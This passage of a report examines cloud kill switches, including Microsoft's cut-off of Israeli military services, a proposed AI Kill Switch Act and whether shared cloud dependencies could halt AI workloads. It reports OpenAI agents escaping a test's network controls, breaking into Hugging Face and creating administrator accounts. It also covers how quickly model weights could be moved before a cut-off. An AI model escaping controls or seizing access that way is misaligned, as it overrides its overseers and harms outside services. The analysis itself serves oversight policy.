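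As with Nayara, Microsoft made the decision itself, but this time it relied on its terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The cut-off was also narrower. A large customer can hold many Azure subscriptions, each covering its own set of resources, and Microsoft disabled only the ones it had specified to the Israeli Ministry of Defense. These included some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its work protecting Israel against cyberattacks. Smith set no date or conditions for restoring the disabled services.

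Microsoft had to decide what to cut off without seeing the contents. Smith said that the company does not read customers' content in such reviews, so its staff had worked from financial statements, internal documents and messages. These showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A provider asked to stop a dangerous AI program would face a similar problem. It can see that a customer is renting thousands of machines, but unless it looks inside them, it may need someone else to tell it what they are doing.

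The long review also gave Unit 8200 time to move its data. The Guardian's follow-up report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, cites several sources who put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes. The unit appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to take it to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

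Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, adds that Israeli military officials told local media they had expected the move, had backed up the data and had suffered no damage to their operations. The officials had good reason to play down any harm, but their account fits the Guardian's. If both are right, the surveillance program may have continued after Microsoft ended its part in it.

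Moving an AI model would take much less time. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, 8,000 terabytes takes about a week to copy. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run, take up far less space. If they came to 2 terabytes, the same connection could copy them in under three minutes. The model would still need suitable machines at the other end, but if a provider announced a review before cutting off access, the weights might already have been moved by the time it acted.

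Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, takes the case as proof that private companies, not just governments, hold "kill switches". He sees some value in this, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and a spy agency's internal watchdogs may be weak. But he warns that companies must be very careful about cutting off a security agency that has stored sensitive data with them. If they do it often, agencies may stop relying on private providers, especially foreign ones. He also asks where such a policy would end, since a government could use Word or Excel for surveillance too.

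### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI had to halt AI agents running on its own systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and had linked it to the break-in by the next day.

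In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists what it stopped:

| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or blocked |
|---|---|
| 19–20 | The test itself, first the active runs and then any new ones |
| 20 | All outgoing network connections from workloads in the research environment, at least at first |
| By 23 | All workloads using the family of unreleased models that included the main one involved |
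| 25 | All training and inference (running a trained model) related to that main model, and to others derived from it |
| 29 | One more saved version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic |

OpenAI used its own controls for the cut-offs, which began with a single test and then extended to whole models. Its staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the systems the agents had broken into. Part of the research environment ran on a public cloud, but OpenAI's description of the response does not mention any cloud provider suspending an account or closing a region.

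OpenAI had good reasons to prefer narrower measures to suspending an entire cloud account. A suspension might have stopped unrelated research and taken away systems and records that the investigators needed. OpenAI could stop the test and leave its other work running.

OpenAI's own controls did not extend to outside services, however. The agents had also used credentials belonging to users of those services, which had to protect themselves. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. If the agents had set up copies of themselves on servers rented from another company, OpenAI would have needed that company's help to shut the copies down. OpenAI did not report any such copies.

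The last row of the table shows a more ordinary problem, which is that a company can't stop a model completely unless it knows everywhere the model is running. OpenAI had reported all workloads from this model family shut down by 23 July, then found another saved version six days later.

OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of test, agent or workload. The company also monitors its models' actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of such a sign. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the plan.

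OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert. Such a test would fail closed, so a broken alert system could stop harmless work, much as Google's broken quota check did in June 2025.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

No law required OpenAI to take these steps. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the US government order a company to shut down an AI system. The text Lieu published is dated 13 July, so drafting began before the disclosure.

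The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the power to issue orders, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means any of the following, outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI system down;
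- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

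The bill's published text would let the government use this power only after an incident has happened. The government would not always have to wait for deaths or damage, because a system hiding an action from its monitors would also count as an incident. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which suggests that the government could act on a danger alone.

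The order must be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary could tell the company to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to write rules requiring companies to keep the technical ability to do all this. In writing them, it would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing the system down, giving it less computing power or moving work that depends on it to an earlier version.

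A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this, for instance by audit or inspection. Because the company keeps the weights, it could restart the model later. But the bill does not set an expiry date for an order or a procedure for restarting a system once the danger has passed.

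The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could therefore wait up to a week after the order for a decision. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Nayara had no such procedure when Microsoft suspended its services, and had to sue.

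The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The smallest company it covers would earn $500 million a year from its AI system, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum emergency fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15 percent of daily revenue. A large company might find it cheaper to pay for a while than to shut down its main product, although the government could also take it to court.

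### Who falls under the bill

The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system, or a larger system that contains it, and offers the AI system to others, for example as a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the AI system in the previous calendar year. Developing the AI system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices.

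The bill does not name cloud companies. A cloud company that only rents servers to an AI developer would probably fall outside it, because the company does not operate the developer's model. But a company that runs a model itself and sells access to it, as Google does with Gemini, could meet all three conditions. The government could then order Google to stop Gemini or to block a particular customer from using it. Because that order would concern Gemini, it would give the government no obvious power to make Google close the customer's cloud account.

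This leaves a gap if a thief copies a developer's model and runs it on servers rented under a false name. The developer could not shut down those servers, even if it can shut down its own. The cloud provider could do so by closing the account, but if it only rents out the servers, the bill as written would not let the Secretary order it to. The provider would have to act under its own terms of service, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, and would first have to find out what the servers were running.

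The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered AI system by rule, within 90 days and then every year. A future Secretary might try to use these updates to cover cloud providers, although a court could decide that this went beyond an update.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the July 2026 incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the incident began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill exempts structured testing and applies to companies that offer their systems to others. However, the bill defines red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as taking place in a "controlled environment", and the agents had escaped from theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. One of the two models was also a version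 of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells. But the exemption extends to "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI would have had a reasonable case that the incident was exempt.

Some Republicans support the general idea. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky joined Lieu on 8 October in backing a required off switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Both men opposed slowing AI development in general and saw the ability to stop one dangerous system as an alternative to a broader pause.

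Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill between the November elections and the arrival of new members on 3 January 2027. But on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, four months after its introduction. If Congress does not pass it before 3 January, it will lapse and Lieu will have to introduce it again. His party elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House on 18 November, which may help him later.

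## Which shared dependencies the providers are removing

Since the outages of 2025, AWS, Google and Microsoft have repaired some of the shared systems that failed and promised to repair others. AWS now offers customers a second region for staff logins and for DNS changes, and Microsoft has rebuilt parts of Front Door so that one bad setting is less likely to crash every server. But in mid-2026 AWS still ran its most important shared dependency, a single IAM control plane for all its commercial regions, in Virginia.

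### AWS's repairs after October 2025

AWS promised to correct the race condition in DynamoDB's DNS software before switching the DNS automation back on. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove, build tests for the lease system that had jammed, and make the systems that send out network settings accept less work when too much is already waiting. Its summary of the outage gave no dates for any of these changes.

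Suppose those systems can connect 100 new servers a minute. If they stop accepting launches once 1,000 servers are waiting, nobody waits more than about ten minutes for a working connection. Customers whose launches AWS refuses at least know to try again, whereas in October some customers got servers they could not reach.

BTW Media found no independently audited record of when AWS finished each repair or how well it had tested the repairs, so customers mostly have to rely on AWS's own account.

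These repairs should make failures in Virginia rarer or shorter, but they don't stop other regions from depending on Virginia. AWS's list omits the root login and the general sign-in address, both of which had failed for customers elsewhere. It also omits Redshift's calls to Virginia, though AWS had described those as a defect and may have fixed them without announcing it.

### Logins and credentials

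AWS has gone further with temporary credentials. In most regions, requests to the worldwide STS address no longer go to Virginia, and customers don't have to change anything. According to AWS, requests to that address still go to Virginia from opt-in regions, which a customer must switch on before using. Software in those regions needs to use the region's own address to avoid the dependency.

Staff logins were a worse problem for some companies in October 2025. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, described an application built to run in several regions. The company's security team had set up Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service for staff, only in Virginia. Nobody could sign in to move the application to another region, and by the time staff had taken the root credentials out of the vault, systems were recovering. The story is unverified, but it is consistent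 with AWS's summary that customers with Identity Center in Virginia could not use it to sign in that night.

In February 2026, AWS (2026) began to let companies copy Identity Center to additional regions. If the primary region fails, staff can sign in through another and use the permissions they already have. AWS copies user identities, permissions and login sessions automatically, but the company has to choose the extra regions and meet several conditions:

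- It must use the version of Identity Center that covers a whole organization, in one of the 17 commercial regions that AWS enables by default.
- Its staff must sign in through an outside identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID, as AWS explained when it launched the feature.
- It needs an encryption key that works in every region it uses.

A company that signs in to AWS through an outside identity provider also depends on that provider. Companies using Entra ID, for example, could still have had trouble signing in on 29 October 2025, when Microsoft listed Entra ID among the services that the Front Door outage affected.

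Administrators still manage Identity Center from the primary region. If that region is Virginia and it fails, employees can use their existing access through Frankfurt, but administrators may be unable to grant new access or remove it from someone the company has just fired.

Nine months after the launch, on 15 November 2026, a problem in Virginia again disrupted Identity Center. According to outages.live's *Increased Connectivity issues in US-EAST-1 (N. Virginia)* (2026), AWS posted its first notice at 12:39 UTC and warned of connection problems in the region, failed Identity Center sign-ins and trouble opening new AWS accounts. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* reported that AWS's dashboard listed 11 affected services, including Amazon Connect and CloudWatch, before AWS resolved the problems, but it gave no cause.

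AWS did not say in its early notices whether sign-in failed only for companies whose Identity Center was in Virginia. The notices also don't show whether companies with a second region signed in through it, so the incident is poor evidence of how well the new feature works. It does show that a fault in Virginia could still interrupt staff logins in late 2026.

AWS has added a similar option to Cognito, the service that companies use to sign in their own customers. InfoQ (2026) put the price on the cheaper of two plans at $0.0045 a month per active user for each extra region. An app with a million monthly users would therefore pay $4,500 a month to keep its logins available in one more region.

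### DNS changes

On 26 November 2025, five weeks after the outage, AWS launched a feature that moves the handling of DNS changes to Oregon when Virginia is impaired. AWS's *Amazon Route 53 announces accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* (2025) sets a 60-minute target for restoring customers' ability to make changes. The feature is free, but customers have to switch it on, as The Stack noted.

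The 60 minutes begin when AWS detects the problem, according to AWS's *Enabling accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records*. In December 2021, customers could not change DNS records from 7:30 AM to 2:30 PM. If AWS had counted from its first public notice at 8:22 AM and met its target, the ticket firm in the earlier example could have redirected its buyers at about 9:22 AM, five hours sooner. The firm would still have lost almost two hours of sales. In an outage shorter than an hour, the feature might not help.

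The feature also covers only public DNS records. A company's servers often find each other through private DNS names, and changes to those still depend on Virginia. The feature probably would not have helped with the firm's third step either, creating a load balancer in Oregon. Customers switch the feature on for their own domains, but AWS creates the load balancer's name in a domain that AWS manages. The firm would still need to create the load balancer in advance.

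Faster changes do not help when DNS answers fail. On 10 February 2026, CloudFront, AWS's network for delivering web content, had DNS errors worldwide for about an hour. Akamai's *AWS Operational DNS Issues* (2026) warned that users of a customer-login service might have to reload pages. AWS confirmed full recovery at 2:34 PM Pacific time, about an hour and a half after the errors began. A company using CloudFront in front of servers in several regions could have had errors in all of them.

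### A separate cloud in Europe

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is a separate cloud for customers in the European Union that want more independence from the rest of the company. Another commenter on Hacker News says it is its own partition, named aws-eusc. If so, a failure of IAM's control plane in Virginia should not affect it.

This separation is somewhat inconvenient for customers. A German hospital with servers in AWS's ordinary Frankfurt region would need new accounts and permissions to keep a backup in the European Sovereign Cloud. When a nurse left, the hospital would have to remove her access separately in each place.

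Most AWS customers remain in the commercial partition and share its control planes. Those who want AWS to send notices about global services such as IAM to their own software also need a rule in the Virginia region, as BTW Media pointed out. If that region failed, a warning about IAM might arrive late or not at all.

### Google's promises

In its report on the June 2025 incident, which Ventrata reposted, Google promised to make Service Control fail open and to audit every system that uses data copied worldwide, but set no deadlines. It also promised, again without a deadline, to spread such data in steps, with enough time to find problems.

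Gradual copying is the more important of these two repairs, because permission checks, unlike quota checks, cannot safely fail open. Blank fields in the permission data could still cause errors worldwide unless Google copied that data gradually.

Google also promised to use feature flags for all changes to critical programs and to make sure its systems wait a random time before retrying. Service Control had lacked both precautions. Google also said it would keep its monitoring and public notices working during Google Cloud outages. The June 2025 report cannot show whether Google later did all this.

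Shared checks were still causing failures across regions eight months later, when the Gemini models' shared safety filter lost capacity on 27 February 2026 and caused an outage. It isn't clear whether the configuration change behind the outage spread through the kind of system Google had promised to audit. Failing open would have been a doubtful remedy, because requests would have reached the models unfiltered.

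Google acknowledged that gradual copying has a drawback for data, such as quotas, that is supposed to change everywhere at once. It said it would spread such data in steps regardless of the business need for speed. Suppose a thief steals a company's credentials and rents machines to mine cryptocurrency, and the company cuts its quota to stop him from renting more. If the new limit takes an hour to reach every region, he can keep renting machines in the regions that still have the old one.

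### Microsoft's repairs to Front Door

Microsoft published a more detailed schedule. Tiwari and colleagues listed which repairs to Front Door were complete on 19 December 2025 and when they expected to finish the rest:

| Repair | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| More stages, and longer waits between them, when sending out customers' settings | Complete |
| Servers keep handling traffic if their master process crashes | Complete |
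| A crashed server recovers in about an hour, instead of four and a half | Complete |
| A separate process on each server tests new settings first | Due January 2026 |
| A crashed server recovers in under ten minutes | Due March 2026 |
| More of Microsoft's own services can switch automatically to a separate fleet | Due March 2026 |
| Division of Front Door into small cells | Due June 2026 |

The separate fleet is a second set of Front Door servers for Microsoft's own critical services, so a customer such as the furniture shop would benefit only indirectly, for example if the Azure Portal stayed available. By December, Microsoft had connected a first group of the services that failed on 29 October. The second fleet ran on day-old settings, so engineers would have about a day to notice a bad setting before it reached those servers.

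Microsoft calls the new testing process the Food Taster. Each server runs one, isolated from the processes that handle customers' traffic. When new settings arrive, the Food Taster loads them first. If it crashes or rejects them, the rest of the server never receives them and keeps using its old settings. If they load, the master process loads them too and passes them to the processes that handle customers' traffic.

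The cells are meant to limit the damage when bad settings get through anyway. Tiwari and colleagues explain that Front Door puts thousands of customers on the same servers and that giving each customer separate hardware is impractical. If Microsoft divided 200,000 customers into 1,000 cells, a setting that crashed one cell would affect about 200 of them. But every request still has to reach the right cell, so a fault in the system that directs traffic to the cells could affect every customer.

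The schedule dates from December 2025, so it cannot show whether Microsoft met its 2026 deadlines. During the Exchange Online outage of November 2026, the service still had only one usable gateway, eight months after the date set for moving more services to the separate fleet. Microsoft's work on second entrances was therefore incomplete. The outage does not settle whether Microsoft met its deadlines, because Microsoft traced it to a defect in Windows and not to Front Door's settings.

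### Why some control stays in one place

Most of AWS's new features let another region use existing permissions or take over when Virginia fails. They do not let two regions change the same record independently, for practical reasons that apply to any provider.

Names have to be unique. If customers in Sydney and London ask for the storage name "harbor-photos" at the same moment, two regions deciding independently might both grant it. One solution is to have a single region decide, and another is to have the regions vote. With five regions and a rule that three must agree, any two groups of three share at least one region. If each region votes for only one customer, both customers can't get the name. The system can also survive the loss of two regions.

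But a vote takes time, because messages have to cross oceans. It also ties the regions together, so a software defect in the voting system could stop all five. When AWS planned its Irish region, it rejected a worldwide storage system partly because errors could spread this way.

A provider can avoid both solutions by dividing up the names in advance, as AWS did in 2026 when it let customers reserve their own sets of storage names. A region then doesn't have to check whether a name is taken elsewhere, because no other customer can use it. Dividing up names doesn't work for a shop's web address, which has to lead to the right place from everywhere in the world.

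In a post on Route 53, AWS describes its use of one region for DNS changes as deliberate. AWS designs the part that answers DNS lookups to be available 100 percent of the time and backs it with a service guarantee, which does not cover the control planes that handle changes.

Changes to permissions need an agreed order. Suppose an administrator in Frankfurt deletes a contractor's login just as a colleague in Oregon gives him more access. With one control plane, AWS handles one change before the other, and every region eventually receives the same result. If Frankfurt and Oregon could each change permissions while the connection between them was down, the contractor would be locked out in Frankfurt but could still log in through Oregon. When the connection returned, the system could keep the later change, but if a clock was a few seconds wrong, it might restore access that the company had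 meant to remove.

Even systems that copy most of their data can leave gaps of this kind. InfoQ noted that Cognito does not share its count of failed logins between regions. If a company locked an account after five wrong passwords, an attacker could make five guesses in Frankfurt and another five in Ireland. Identity Center has a similar gap. AWS's *Replicate IAM Identity Center to an additional Region* warns that AWS does not copy changes to an encryption key's access rules. An administrator who withdraws someone's access to the key must do so in every region, because the old rule stays in force until she changes it there.

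Central control also makes it easier to revoke access quickly. An administrator can give IAM one instruction, and AWS copies it to all regions. If 17 regions kept separate records, she would need to give 17 instructions. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that a thief could still use a stolen login in at least one region would be about 16 percent.

These advantages lead providers to create new shared services while they repair old ones. AWS released a preview of IAM Credential Broker on 29 November 2026. It supplies programs and AI agents with credentials for outside systems such as Salesforce, Azure and Google Cloud. According to @IT's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, the service stores the original secrets and often gives programs only short-lived keys. Once a user approves an agent's access, the service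 renews these keys in the background.

A company could use such a service as a single place to cut off an agent's access to many outside systems. But if the service failed for long enough, the agent's keys would expire and the agent would lose access to Azure even though Azure was working. AWS offers the preview in all its commercial regions, but that alone does not mean each region can run it independently.

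### Safer changes are slower changes

Microsoft's repairs to Front Door show how a provider can make accidents less likely by slowing changes down. Before October 2025, a customer's new settings reached every site within five to ten minutes. After the outage, Microsoft added stages and lengthened the waits between them. Tiwari and colleagues reported that the same change then took about 45 minutes.

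Suppose the settings go out in five equal stages and contain a fault that crashes a server six minutes after it loads them. In a ten-minute rollout, each stage lasts two minutes, so the settings have reached the fourth stage when the first servers crash. In a 45-minute rollout, each stage lasts nine minutes, so the first servers crash before the second stage begins. The longer wait helps only if the fault appears during it. The defect in the Exchange Online gateway took three months to cause trouble, and no provider could wait that long between stages for every change.

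The extra time also delays changes that customers urgently need. If the furniture shop adds a rule to block an attacker, the last Front Door site may not receive it for 45 minutes. An attacker sending 1,000 requests a minute through that site could get 45,000 past the shop's defenses, compared with 10,000 in a ten-minute rollout.

Microsoft has also removed the shortcut that caused the 9 October outage. Its engineers must now send clean-up work through the same stages and health checks as other changes. This protects customers from rushed changes, but it also delays anyone with a good reason to act quickly.

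Microsoft intended the 45-minute delay to be temporary. It planned to shorten the delay to near its earlier level once every server had a Food Taster, because each server would then test new settings for itself. However, the Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so it could miss a fault that appears only under heavy load.

Some of the other protections could also delay an urgent change. If a server's master process crashes, the server keeps handling customers' traffic but cannot accept new settings, including a rule to block an attacker. If the separate fleet still runs on day-old settings, it might let through something Microsoft has blocked on the main fleet until the following day.

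Providers roll out some kinds of change more slowly than others. Microsoft builds more than 12 hours of waiting into the rollout of each daily update to Front Door's shared security data, such as lists of known attackers. That is much slower than its rollout of customers' settings but much faster than its rollout of new software, which takes weeks.

A provider could also keep a faster route for sending a few emergency switches prepared in advance. In June 2025, once the red button was ready, Google's engineers needed about 15 minutes to send it to every region. Such a switch is safer to send quickly than an ordinary change because it does only one thing and engineers can test it beforehand. But anyone who gained control of the route, or used it by mistake, could turn off a service worldwide before the usual checks could stop them.

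## Whether a shared dependency could be used to halt an AI workload

Most of the outages described so far did not stop machines that were already running. Two accidents in May 2026 did, one when part of an AWS data center overheated and the other when Google Cloud suspended a customer's account by mistake. Neither began with a failure in a shared dependency, which is an early reason to doubt that breaking such a dependency is a good way to halt an AI workload.

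### An overheated data center and a suspended account

On 7 May 2026, several cooling units failed at an AWS data center in Northern Virginia. Quartz (2026) reported that the heat caused a power loss at 4:20 PM Pacific time, which disabled servers and disks in one availability zone. The region has six zones, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*, and AWS said the others were unaffected. By 9:12 PM, AWS had restored power to some equipment. At 3:54 the next morning, several services were still impaired, including SageMaker, which customers use to build and run machine-learning models.

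In May some servers stopped, but AWS could advise customers who needed to recover quickly to launch replacements in the other zones. This was almost the reverse of October 2025, when customers in Virginia kept their running servers but could not start new ones.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase could not recover so easily, and its customers could not trade for nearly seven hours. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) explains that the program matching buyers with sellers ran on five servers, which Coinbase had placed close together to make trading fast. At least three of the five had to agree before a trade could go through. The overheating stopped three, leaving too few to approve trades. Coinbase's engineers had to change the code and rebuild the group of servers by hand.

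Few companies were as exposed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Reliability fail* identified no other company that had a global outage, although ITPro listed the gambling company FanDuel among those affected.

A large AI training run has the same weakness as Coinbase's program, because its machines work in sync. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of AI models, says that the failure of a single GPU (the kind of chip that does most of the computing in AI) may force the whole job to restart. A power cut in one building could therefore halt a training run there, but a company that serves a finished model from several regions would lose only part of its capacity.

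More violent damage to data centers has also had limited reach. In March 2026, according to Haranas, drone strikes cut power at AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers moved their work to other AWS data centers.

Twelve days after the overheating, Google Cloud stopped all of Railway's machines on its service at once. Railway runs applications for software developers on its own servers and on others rented from Google and AWS. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's main account on 19 May, along with many other companies' accounts. They put the suspension at 22:20 UTC, but Railway's first alarm went off at 22:10, so the suspension had probably begun by then. Google has not publicly explained the suspension, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account,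 Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

Nayara's suspension in 2025 mainly affected office software, so it did not show what happens to rented servers when a provider suspends an account. When Railway's account was suspended, all of its servers at Google stopped and their disks became inaccessible.

Railway's machines at AWS and in its own facilities kept running, but the software that directed users to them got its list of addresses from a control plane that Railway ran on Google Cloud. When the software's cached copy of the list began to expire at 22:35, users received "not found" errors for applications that were running normally. At the worst point, nobody could reach anything on Railway, which has 3 million users.

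A customer may need many hours to recover from an account suspension, even when the provider lifts it quickly. Google restored Railway's account at 22:29, within 20 minutes of the first alarm, but the servers stayed off. Railway did not have all its disks back until 23:54, the first servers returned at 01:30, and engineers were still restoring customers' applications at 04:00. The outage lasted about eight hours.

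### Six dependencies side by side

The table compares how the shared dependencies behaved when they failed, with the customer's account in the last row. "Responders" means both the provider's engineers and the customers trying to manage their own systems.

| Dependency | What stops | What continues | Time to effect | Who else is hit | Do responders keep their tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | New connections to the service behind the name | Running servers | Immediate in October 2025; slower where computers have stored a good answer | Everyone who uses that name | In part; some of AWS's repair tools failed too |
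| Identity and temporary credentials | New logins; cloud access for software whose keys expire | Software with valid keys; work that needs no cloud service | Immediate for logins; minutes to days for keys | Every customer who relies on the same login or key service | Some customers cannot sign in |
| Replicated policy | Many requests to the provider's services | Running servers | Seconds | Customers in every region | Google's engineers did; many customers did not |
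| Machine launching | New and replacement machines | Running servers | Hours to weeks, depending on spare machines | Everyone launching machines in the region | AWS lost its monitoring in December 2021 |
| Entry network | Users' access | Probably the machines behind it | Under two hours for most gateway servers in November 2026 | Every service behind the same entrance | Not fully, until Microsoft rerouted its portal |
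| Customer account | The customer's machines at that provider | Its machines elsewhere, though users may not reach them | Minutes | The customer's own users | The provider does; the customer does not |

Only the failure in the last row directly stops machines that are already running. A faulty policy takes effect at least as quickly, but it mostly stops programs from using the provider's services. That may be enough to stop an AI agent, but not a training run with its data on local disks.

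### The case for using a halt point

The first argument for using a shared dependency to halt an AI workload is speed. In June 2025, Google's faulty policy reached every region within seconds, far faster than anyone could have telephoned the data center managers. A dangerous program that can copy itself to new machines might leave very little time to respond.

A customer can protect a workload against a flood by running it in five regions. Officials trying to stop that workload would have to stop it separately in each region, but a dependency shared by all five would let them stop it with a single action, without the customer's cooperation.

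Using a halt point would also take few people. One provider's engineers could do it without new laws about chips or special equipment in every data center, because the dependencies already exist. Past accidents have tested some of them more realistically than any exercise could.

The outages only partly support the idea that a shared dependency could halt an AI workload. Google's policy spread in seconds, but running servers stayed up, so the speed of a failure is weak evidence of how soon a computation would end. The shared systems covered many regions, but only those of one company. A failure in every region also affects every customer, so hospitals and police forces would lose service along with the dangerous program.

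Relying on a small number of people has risks as well as benefits. If officials can use a shared dependency to halt a workload, intruders may be able to do the same. If only a few engineers understand the system, the halt may last until they can repair it, as happened with DynamoDB's DNS records.

### Why breaking the control plane can disable the off switch

A more basic objection is that breaking the control plane to stop an AI program would leave the program running and deprive its owner of the usual ways to stop it. When an AI company finds one of its programs doing something dangerous on rented servers, it can use the control plane to delete the servers, withdraw the program's permissions or change the DNS record that directs users to it.

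Closing the account might not work either, because AWS handles that through a control plane too. The expired leases of October 2025 may have similarly prevented some owners from stopping their servers.

Capital One describes a smaller version of the problem, in which the same job could run in two regions at once. Many companies have jobs that start automatically, for example when a file arrives. A company that moves its work to another region during an outage has to turn off the trigger in the region it is leaving, and in a complicated outage it may be unable to.

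Ed Peters, an engineer at the bank, suggests using a database shared by both regions to record which one is in charge. Each job checks this record before doing anything else. Staff can change the record from the healthy region, and the switch can work while the control plane is down because reading and writing data are data plane operations.

An AI company could build an off switch on the same principle. Its agents would read a value before each task and stop if it was "off". The company would have to decide whether an agent that cannot read the value should keep working (fail open) or stop (fail closed). The switch would control only software that checks it, and somebody running a stolen copy of the model would have no reason to include the check.

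### Refusing one customer's requests

The objection is much weaker if the provider keeps the shared control plane running and uses it to refuse requests from a particular account, user or program. Other customers keep their service, and responders keep their tools.

An administrator can already use AWS's permission checks to halt an AI workload. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke a temporary credential once AWS has issued it. But AWS checks the permissions behind the credential at every request, so an administrator can make it useless by changing those permissions.

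AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a ready-made rule that denies access to everyone who took on a given role before the moment of revocation, including users doing harmless work. The rule does not affect sessions that begin afterwards, so an administrator who wants to keep a program out must also deny it new sessions. AWS has separately published instructions for cutting off particular users, in one account or across a whole organization.

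Those controls belong to the customer. The provider can go further, as Google did with Railway's account and Microsoft did with some of the Israeli military's subscriptions.

If a program makes no requests, the provider cannot stop it by refusing them and has to shut down the server it runs on. The provider can do this because the control plane is still working. Railway's case suggests that suspending an account can both block requests and shut down servers, at least at Google.

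This answers the objection only if we give up the idea that a halt point is a component somebody stops. The halt succeeds only if the shared component works well, so an official who wanted to be able to stop AI programs would have good reason to want IAM's control plane in Virginia made more reliable.

A targeted refusal can still affect the wrong customers. In February 2026, according to Haranas, a clean-up job at Cloudflare misread an empty value and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses instead of only unused ones. The outage lasted six hours. Google's automated action likewise affected Railway and many other accounts. Someone would need to check a halt order's target before carrying it out, which would use up some of the time the halt is meant to save.

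### How long a workload lasts without new machines

Blocking launches is the least disruptive measure in the table because it leaves running machines alone. It would halt a workload only as machines broke and could not be replaced. The figures below are rough estimates, based on Meta's report, of how long that would take. They are illustrative because they apply one company's experience to workloads that may differ a great deal.

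Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on as many as 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days of training, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every 3.1 hours. If each interruption had removed a server from the job and no new servers could be launched, the job would have lasted about 3.1 hours per spare server. With ten spares, it would have run for a little over a day.

That estimate is probably too short, because only about 78 percent of the interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and a server can often return to work after a restart. Counting only the hardware problems gives almost four hours per spare.

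Some developers keep spare servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on training a smaller model, describes a reserve of four servers for the 60 in use, which held 480 GPUs, or eight each. The team had hardware problems almost every week. If it had lost one server a week, the reserve would have lasted about a month. Meta's 16,384 GPUs would fill 2,048 such servers, and a proportional reserve would be about 137. If Meta used one spare every 3.1 hours, the reserve would last nearly 18 days.

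A fleet that answers users' questions loses capacity more gradually, because the remaining servers can carry on when one fails. Meta's rate works out to about 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each interruption again removes one server, a fleet of 1,000 would take about four weeks to shrink by a tenth. Many users might not notice any change in the first week.

Other training jobs have failed much more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Since those jobs were only a sixteenth the size of the Llama 3 run, each GPU was causing about six times as many failures. The estimates change accordingly:

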